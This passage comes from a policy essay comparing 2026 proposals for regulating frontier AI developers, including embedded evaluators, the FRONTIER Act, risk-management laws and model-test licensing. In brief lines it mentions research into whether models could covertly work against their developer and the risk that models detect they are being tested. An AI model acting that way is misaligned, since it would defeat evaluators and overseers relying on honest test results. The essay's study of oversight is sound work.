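The most detailed recent plan of this kind is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The trigger depends partly on the model, and the regulator would have to review the computing threshold regularly. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already considered such mixed schemes and thought them a sensible intermediate step, although these schemes keep some of the drawbacks of a model-based trigger.

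The blueprint would require each developer to publish a safety framework that meets minimum federal standards. Government teams would test the models, while a separate oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine the developer's safety practices. ARI wants both because each can reveal failures the other would miss.

Examiners would check whether the developer follows its own framework, and private verifiers might eventually help with this. Examiners would also judge whether the framework is good enough to meet the federal standards, a judgement ARI would never let the government delegate. Officials would keep doing a share of all examinations themselves so that they did not lose the skill.

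Examinations would follow a schedule, but a safety incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt an extra one. If examiners saw an imminent risk of severe harm that no existing standard addressed, they would have to report it immediately. The government could then order a halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The scheme would not require developers to hold a licence, but a licensing authority could use the same kind of team.

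### Embedded evaluators

While Congress debated such plans, two developers offered a voluntary version. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would follow a model through training and internal use, and could talk to the people building it.

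Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a developer should do this job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic also said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

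The right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

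*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against the company and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

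Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise.

Other researchers agreed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff,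 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Employees may also be wary of talking. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

These programmes are only a few months old and may improve, but they already show what a legal right of access would add. A bank cannot decide which of its staff an examiner may interview, or end the examination after four months. Embedded evaluators can embarrass a developer by publishing a bad finding, but cannot delay a release or withdraw a licence.

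### Capture and pay

Supervisors who spend years with one firm may come to share the views of the clever and friendly people they meet there every week. Others may go easy on a firm because they hope to work for it. Both are forms of regulatory capture, in which officials serve the industry they oversee at the public's expense. Outsiders would struggle to notice either, because supervisors do much of their work confidentially.

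Wills accepts that supervision carries this risk, especially where firms pay far more than the government. To reduce it, regulators move examiners between firms, restrict the jobs they can take afterwards, and study the same question at several firms at once, so that an unusually lenient team stands out. American law, for example, generally makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. ARI's blueprint includes both rotation and limits on job moves.

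With rotation, each new examiner has to relearn what the last one knew, and that knowledge was the main reason for having a permanent team. Limits on later jobs could also put off the experts an AI regulator most needs, because many of them would come from the handful of firms it oversees and might want to return. Comparing firms avoids both problems, so it may be the most useful of these defences.

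Wills concedes that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but he hopes that some talented people would accept lower pay to serve the public and have real authority over important decisions. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. A regulator could also fund better salaries by charging developers fees, as many financial regulators do. It is unclear whether any of this would attract enough people, but a regulator that relied on model tests would need many of the same experts.

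### From examining a firm to approving its managers

None of these proposals would require managers and owners to pass a fit-and-proper test. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse no particular requirement, partly because they may disagree with each other about the details. They mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one possibility. The strictest option they describe, a regime like that for nuclear power, comes closest to vetting people because it includes security clearances for staff and formal training for operators. But a clearance mainly assesses whether someone can be trusted with sensitive material, and a person who holds one could still be a poor chief executive.

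ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. The developer could choose anyone, whereas a British bank needs a regulator's approval before its head of risk can start work. Wills would let supervisors interview staff and revoke licences, but his article does not propose that they approve executives or shareholders. If an investor tried to buy enough votes to dismiss a developer's board, the supervisors might learn of it early but would have no specific power to block the purchase.

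Supervision gives some reason to go further, if banking is a guide. Even a large team of supervisors cannot read everything in a big company, so it relies on managers to tell it what matters. BCCI's managers exploited this reliance for years. A test of candour would help to keep such people out. Supervision would help officials to apply the test, because they could compare what a manager told them with the firm's records.

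Wills's own conditions count against a fitness test for managers. He would give officials discretion only where nothing else works, and a supervisor who can already inspect a developer and delay its releases may not need to choose its chief executive as well. Anyone proposing to add a fitness test would have to show that dishonest or incompetent managers could defeat supervision, and that officials could identify them beforehand.

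## The case for requiring a risk-management system

A government could require each developer to study its own risks, write a plan to manage them and follow that plan. Officials or auditors would then check the plan and the firm's records, and nobody would have to judge whether the chief executive was trustworthy. Regulators of food, chemicals and mining have used rules like this for decades, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois follow the same pattern.

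### Rules on technology, performance and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or methods a firm must use. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule targets the planning stage, so the firm must identify hazards, decide how to control them, monitor the controls and correct failures.

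Suppose a government wants to stop thieves from copying a developer's models. A technology-based rule might require the developer to keep its models on computers with no internet connection. A performance-based rule might require its defences to withstand a month of attacks by hired hackers. A management-based rule would require the developer to list the ways somebody could steal a model, choose its defences and record whether staff maintained them.

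Technology-based rules work best when firms are alike and their methods change slowly, because officials can find one good method and require everyone to use it. Performance-based rules need a result that officials can measure easily. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, because a firm knows its own operations better than an inspector does.

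Meat inspection is one example. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but some meat has to be shipped before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told meat plants to find the points in their own processes where they could control contamination, set a limit at each point, and record whether they stayed within it.

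Frontier AI meets the condition about measurement fairly well. The worst accidents would be rare, as they are at chemical plants, so a regulator could learn little about a developer's safety from several years without one. Frontier AI less clearly meets the condition about variety. The US chemical safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer discuss covers more than 25,000 sites, whereas America has only a handful of frontier developers. But Coglianese and Lazer also count an industry as varied if its technology keeps changing, as AI's does.

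Coglianese later applied the argument to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), written with Colton Crum. They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed limits, which they compare to guardrails. They prefer oversight that works like a leash, which lets a dog explore while somebody stays in charge of it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, gives much the same reasons: the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than the law.

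### Why the firm must both plan and follow the plan

Some laws require a firm to plan but not to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer use a model to show when requiring only planning is enough. In the model, *C* is the cost of planning and *M* is the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only by planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on the expected value, *E(M)*. Without regulation, it will plan if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and then carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

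In their example, there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to the firm. *E(M)* is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Suppose that the government does not require planning but will force the firm to fix any problem it finds, and that there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that costs $2 million to fix. *E(M)* falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. Ball and Ramakrishnan had a similar worry about laws that name dangerous properties of models.

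A duty to plan is enough on its own if the firm will profit from what it discovers. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms more often will neither plan properly nor carry out a costly plan unless they are required to do both. They also warn that if officials cannot judge the planning, firms will write the plans that cost them least. A developer could, for example, publish and fully comply with a safety framework that commits it only to what it already intended to do.

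### Results in factories, food plants and mines

A Massachusetts law requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. A planner authorised by the state must certify the plan, but the factory does not have to follow it. In a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the factories reported on their own conduct and might have made some of the changes anyway.

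Lori Bennear's 2007 study had a better design. Among about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, she compared those in the 14 states with planning laws to those elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Plants subject to the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. The plants reported their own releases to the government, so some of the measured improvement may have come from changes in how they reported.

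This study would be very difficult to repeat for frontier AI. Bennear had data on thousands of plants, each of which reported its releases every year. A researcher studying AI developers would have only a handful of firms and might have no catastrophes to count.

Food safety shows how much depends on the inspectors. Three years after planning rules took effect for American fish processors, most plants' plans still broke them. The Food and Drug Administration visited each plant only about once a year and usually looked at one product line. The line was not running during about half of these visits, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

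The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, because they didn't know enough about microbes to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI auditor might likewise be able to tell that a developer had run a test, but not whether the test was a good one.

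Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found a different problem when they studied Australian mines in 2009. Head offices had introduced detailed safety systems, but at mines where workers and managers distrusted each other, people completed the forms and went on working much as before. An auditor who read only the forms would have concluded that the system was working.

Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that these strategies can bring improvements but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection. If that is right for pollution, where inspectors can at least test river water, a government should be cautious about relying on such strategies alone for AI.

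### The state laws and the European code

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, secures its models, and makes sure internally that staff follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let an official reject a framework for being too weak.

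New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks, but the office will not vet developers' managers as the department vets bankers. Illinois passed its own bill, SB 315, in the run-up to a federal draft of June 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

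The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must write a risk-management framework, give the EU's AI Office access to it and assign responsibility for managing the risks.

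The code also contains a measure on "healthy risk culture", which goes further than the American laws. Its suggested signs include leaders who explain the framework to staff, pay that does not reward excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns. An official could check the survey results and pay rules from documents. Deciding whether leaders set a good example is closer to judging people, which this approach was supposed to avoid. Nuclear regulators have had similar difficulty assessing safety culture.

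### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which would replace the state laws on frontier safety. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

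The bill divides developers by size. Any firm that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A *large* developer is one that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. For a *very large* developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it must also hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private body that checks its safety practices.

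Under the bill, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it builds or operates a frontier model. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years. This is more than bank regulators usually ask about small shareholders. But the bill gives officials no power to reject a statement because of who the owners are, so the scheme is a registration and not a licence. If officials checked and found that an owner had been convicted of fraud, they could not act on it under this part of the bill.

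The verifiers, by contrast, do need a licence. The Department of Commerce can grant one only if it finds that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing developers. The applicant must also describe its staff's technical qualifications. The bill therefore applies something like a fitness test to verifiers but not to the people who run AI developers.

A verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough. It has a defence if it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But the developer chooses its verifier, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that private certifiers have a reason to go easy on their clients. The department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, and verifiers' strictness would depend largely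 on them.

### Following a plan and having an adequate one

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that the auditor certifies each year whether a developer complies with its own framework, while the verifier judges whether following that framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk.

| | Audit of compliance | Assessment of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
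| Who is covered | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Who does it | An independent auditor | A licensed verification organisation |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially followed its framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| If the answer is no | A fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues | Recommended corrections, and an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |

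The last row shows a weakness in the bill. A very large developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, and the verifier then gives its opinion of the response. The developer can be fined for failing to respond or for misleading the government about the findings, but the bill's list of violations does not include failing to make the recommended corrections. A developer could apparently submit a response that the verifier considers inadequate and carry on, unless the danger became imminent or the department's rules closed the gap.

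Fathom, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes close, but it requires someone to judge whether the practices are adequate without clearly requiring the developer to make them so. ARI also argues that developers should not set the standards alone, because they have sometimes retreated from their own commitments.

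Under the bill, the department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and would have to decide how detailed to make them. Coglianese and Lazer use two environmental rules to show why this is difficult. Massachusetts asks factories for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which gives an inspector little to enforce. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that written operating procedures must cover, from starting a process to shutting it down in an emergency. A detailed list is easier to enforce, but firms lose some of the freedom to adapt that justified a management-based rule.

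Under a licence, officials would also have to approve the framework before the developer could begin. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance while the United States does not, apparently because the American regulator lacks the staff. They think advance approval is most useful when it is hard to specify beforehand what an acceptable plan looks like. That is true of frontier AI, and there are so few developers that a government could read every framework closely.

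### Whether judging adequacy means judging managers

Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes management-based regulation as letting firms regulate themselves while the government keeps the power to oversee the adequacy of their internal management. Management consists largely of people, so it is difficult to assess its adequacy without judging them.

The risk officer at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had not signed off every training run. An auditor could report the missing signatures as a breach without knowing much about AI. Suppose that a year later she has signed off every run. The auditor is satisfied, but a verifier learns that the chief executive sets the risk officer's bonus and can dismiss her at will.

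The verifier now has to decide whether the officer could really stop a run. It might ask whether she has ever refused to sign, what happened to the last person who did, and how the chief executive reacts to bad news. Bank regulators ask much the same questions about independence of mind. Even the compliance audit involves some of this judgment, because the bill requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has given senior staff enough power to carry out the framework.

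Judging the safeguards also takes considerable discretion. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion of benefits a year but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 gets an expected loss of $100 million a year and passes the model. Another who puts the chance at 1 in 100 gets $10 billion and fails the model. Nobody has the data to show which verifier is right, so this judgement may be no more objective than one about somebody's character.

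The verifier's review still differs from a fit-and-proper test. The verifier can recommend that Larkfield's risk officer report to the board, and that only the board may dismiss her, without accusing the chief executive of anything. The firm can make the change within weeks, and the verifier can check that it has. A finding that the chief executive is unfit could end her career, so she would be entitled to contest it, perhaps for years. A regulator might reasonably prefer to correct the reporting arrangement first.

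A risk-management requirement works much less well if the chief executive is dishonest. Management-based rules depend heavily on the firm's own records, and Coglianese and Lazer recognise that a firm may falsify them or leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to notice. The firm can use the same knowledge to find hidden dangers and to conceal them. Coglianese and Lazer suggest punishing false records, protecting whistleblowers and having someone outside the firm measure some of the data. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers access to staff and documents, which should make concealment harder.

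But Larkfield's chief executive withheld reports of faulty devices in her last job, and a verifier who knew this would have good reason to doubt the incident register she supplied. The verifier could ask for more checks, but the bill does not specify whether it could also recommend replacing her. A fitness test limited to honesty would deal with this case directly and leave auditors and verifiers to judge the quality of the firm's plans.

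## The case for making model tests the condition of a licence

Supporters of model tests want permission to depend on what an AI system can do, whoever built it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a member of Congress each made a similar proposal, although they disagree about whether a bad result should stop a release. None of them would make a developer's managers, directors or owners pass a fitness test.

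### Why test the model

Good managers can still build a dangerous model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his own company, Anthropic, that showed how AI could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Even if everyone in charge at Anthropic would pass a fitness test, a regulator would not have learned from the test what Mythos could do. A badly run firm such as Larkfield may also build a harmless model.

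A second tester can also repeat a model test to help settle a dispute over the result, whereas more interviews could not settle a dispute between two officials over a chief executive's honesty. Suppose a regulator sets the limit for a certain cyberattack at a 20% success rate, and a government laboratory finds that a model succeeds in 30% of 200 runs. If the developer objects, another laboratory can run the same test. Over 200 runs, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than about six percentage points, so a second result of 27% would support the first. If a result is too close to the limit to be conclusive, four times as many runs would halve the margin of error.

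Developers also have a practical reason to want the tests written down. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after its release, forcing the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A developer that knew the tests and the pass mark in advance could at least plan for them.

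### Five proposals from 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, went further than his employer in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for a standards body that could eventually keep a model off the American market.

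The fifth proposal is the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. Gottheimer had complained in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the voluntary sharing of models under the June executive order "lacks real teeth". MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that his bill would instead require a National Security Agency (NSA) review before a powerful model's first release and again after any substantial change.

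| Proposal | Subject of the test | Tester | Consequence of a bad result | Duties on boards or named officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Possible fines, or a ban on releasing further models | The developer must name an officer accountable for its safety framework |
| OpenAI | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | Recommendations, which the developer must answer publicly | None, but a yearly audit covers governance structures |
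| Google | At first, whether the developer followed its own framework; later, the model | Independent auditors, who report to an industry-funded regulator | A chance to correct the faults; no penalty specified | None, but frameworks must provide for internal governance |
| Hassabis | Cyberattacks, biological threats, deception, attempts to bypass safeguards | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | At first none; later, exclusion from the US market | None, but he encourages developers to vet key personnel |
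| Gottheimer's bill, according to MeriTalk | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | The NSA | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | None reported |

Suppose a tester finds that Larkfield's next model can break into hospital networks. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend safeguards. Larkfield would have to publish the findings and its response, but could then release the model unchanged. Under Gottheimer's bill, Larkfield would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Google's early audits would check only whether Larkfield had followed its own framework, so if the framework set the threshold for cyberattacks too high, the auditor might find nothing wrong.

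In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan of the same title, Khan (2026) objects that a regulator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. Larkfield might fear bad publicity or a lawsuit, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

She also criticises OpenAI's proposal to let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI runs out of time. The rule would then be weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA 30 days and a possible 30 more, but it too allows release if the government misses the deadline, much as Adler could buy her bank shares if the OCC did not act in time. Of the five proposals, the second stage of Hassabis's comes closest to a licence, because a model would have to pass before release. But the permission would cover only that model, and the developer could train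 the next one without permission.

The five also disagree about who should do the testing. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Anthropic would start with private evaluators and hopes a government agency could eventually do the work. Khan points out that certifying private assessors makes most sense when officials have too many assessments to handle, and there are only about five frontier laboratories. That small number seems a good reason for the government to do the testing itself, if it can hire the staff.

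### Anthropic's conditions for blocking a model

Anthropic's plan describes in the most detail when an agency could act. After the developer tests its models, an independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. To stop developers shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

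Anthropic then sets out, as an option for legislators, four grounds for action:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access; or
- the developer or the evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards.

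The first three grounds concern how the developer and evaluator behaved, and only the last concerns the model itself. Conduct matters because a test result is worth little if the developer chose a friendly tester or withheld some of the evidence.

Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency. The agency might have to go to court, as in the draft bill based on the framework, and might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another limit would stop it from disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. This is meant to prevent political favouritism, but it would apparently also stop the agency from blocking a model because the developer's chief executive was a proven liar. The agency could still seek penalties if the lie concerned the required tests or disclosures.

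Like the officer in ARI's blueprint, the accountable officer in Anthropic's proposal could be anyone the developer chose. The developer would have to certify each year that it had followed its own framework, and would face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation, but the proposal does not mention penalties for the officer personally.

Evaluators would face closer scrutiny, as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act. They would have to certify their independence and might have to disclose their shareholdings, board seats and past employment.

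### What FINRA does that the AI proposals leave out

Hassabis and Google both take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe it as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They note that three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Hassabis hoped his proposed body would be working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

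Such a body could pay well and write rules quickly. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and thinks Congress would never let a government agency pay that. But Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that critics fear the new rules would entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers and staff to get through a complicated certification process.

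FINRA devotes much of its work to individuals. People who sell securities for a member firm, or supervise those who do, must register with FINRA and normally pass an examination. A felony conviction in the past ten years disqualifies someone unless FINRA lets a firm employ them. FINRA can also bar people from the industry for misconduct. A firm needs FINRA's approval before a new owner takes 25% or more of its equity. But FINRA does not generally test the shares and bonds that brokers sell.

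Hassabis and Google have therefore borrowed FINRA's funding and legal structure but given the new body a very different job. Google proposes no register of individuals, although it also cites the state bar associations as a model, and American lawyers must pass a character review before they can practise. Hassabis would encourage developers to vet "key personnel" themselves but does not explain what for. In his list the phrase comes straight after cybersecurity, so he may be thinking mainly of spies and saboteurs.

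Thomas's own design comes closest to FINRA's register. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and those who sign off evaluations could need a licence from the new body. An officer who might lose her licence would have a good reason not to sign a misleading report, and she could take the licence to another employer if she fell out with her managers. But a chief executive who pressed her to sign would not need a licence, and neither would the company's investors.

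Thomas pays more attention to who runs the regulator. He wants most of its board to have no material business ties to the industry, and notes that FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. He would also have the regulator's staff audit a developer's practices from the choice of training data onwards, and would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's employees would use them. These requirements go further than a test before public release and resemble the supervision that Wills proposes.

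### What aviation regulators approve besides aircraft

Amodei prefers a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He thinks frontier models, like aircraft, should undergo technical tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so Anthropic supported only disclosure rules. He believes the dangers are now clear enough to justify binding rules.

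The FAA tests aircraft, but it also approves organisations. A manufacturer needs one certificate for an aircraft's design and another to produce it. To get the production certificate, it must name an accountable manager and show the FAA that it has an adequate quality system. In Europe, a company that designs large airliners normally also needs approval as a design organisation, and regulators assess its nominees for certain senior posts.

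Airlines face something much closer to a fit-and-proper test. A large American airline must have qualified people in five posts, including a director of safety and a chief pilot. The FAA can refuse the airline a certificate if it gives one of these posts to somebody who helped cause another operator to lose its certificate. The Department of Transportation separately reviews a new airline's managers, finances and record of obeying the law. American citizens must hold at least 75% of the airline's voting shares.

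Whether these rules are a precedent for AI depends on whether a developer is more like an aircraft manufacturer or an airline. It designs a product, like a manufacturer, but it usually also runs the product on its own servers for millions of customers, like an airline. Amodei uses only the part of the comparison about aircraft. The full comparison would be grounds for vetting a developer's senior managers as well as its models.

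The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a regulator that tests products still needs companies to be honest with it. The FAA certified the aircraft, and two of them then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes, and the FAA had left that software out of its report on pilot training. An AI developer could mislead a tester about how it had trained a model or which version it planned to release. But the two pilots were not senior executives, so a fitness test for Boeing's board and top managers would probably not have caught them.

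### Whether better tests are enough

The main objection to relying on model tests is that they may miss or misrepresent what a model would do, for example because the model can detect that it is being tested. Repeating a test does not solve this, since two laboratories using the same flawed test would probably both get the wrong answer. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure two of the main risks in OpenAI's plan, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up its own development.

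Supporters reply that the remedy is to improve the tests. Hassabis would update them perhaps every three months and replace any that had become too easy. Developers would help write the tests at first, but the standards body would eventually create its own and keep them secret so developers could not train their models to pass. Anthropic concedes that the science is young and suggests that legislators could start with lighter powers and revisit them as models and evaluators improve.

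This reply is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, where testers can see whether a model has broken into a practice network. It is weaker for loss of control, because researchers would first have to agree on what a good test would measure. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it tests. Khan wants the government to have the final say over the methods and publish them, and independent researchers to check that they work. Publishing the methods would make them easier to check, but the test questions would have to stay secret.

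## The case against licensing on judgements of character and governance

Opponents of this kind of licence argue that it would protect companies already in the market, that officials could use it against firms they dislike, and that nobody knows enough about running an AI developer safely to write the test. No fitness test for AI developers exists, so they argue mostly from older licences and from how the US government treated AI companies in 2026.

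The National AI Charter Act is the proposal most exposed to all three arguments. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released this framework, modelled on the licensing of national banks, on 1 October 2026 but has not introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a smaller one would need approval from a new federal authority. Companies would have to seek approval again every ten years. Each board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

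### Incumbents and the cost of entry

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), he recalls that broadcasting licences were meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually got those expectations weakened or removed, and the licences ended up protecting the businesses that held them. He expects AI licences to enrich incumbents in the same way.

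The comparison is imperfect. The FCC had to keep somebody out because two stations cannot share a frequency, whereas a fitness test has no fixed number of places and the OCC can charter every bank that qualifies. But the cost of qualifying can also keep firms out. In the week of Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity warned in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that OpenAI could easily afford a licence, while a startup might deliberately stay small to avoid needing one.

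Governance tests may be especially hard on newcomers. Suppose that meeting bank-style requirements costs a developer $20 million a year in lawyers, record-keeping and outside directors. That is 1% of the budget of a firm that spends $2 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of a newcomer that spends $100 million. The larger firm probably also has compliance staff who know how to write applications that satisfy examiners, so a newcomer that takes more care over its models might still submit the worse application.

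Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries most about lobbying by professions and industries that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and the media. A single regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's work. He is less worried about AI companies seeking protection, because technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry in recent decades. Jayapal's framework shows how a licence can acquire aims besides safety. It would require companies to bargain with unions and bar them from compelling employees to train AI systems designed to replace them.

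### The June order and the August framework

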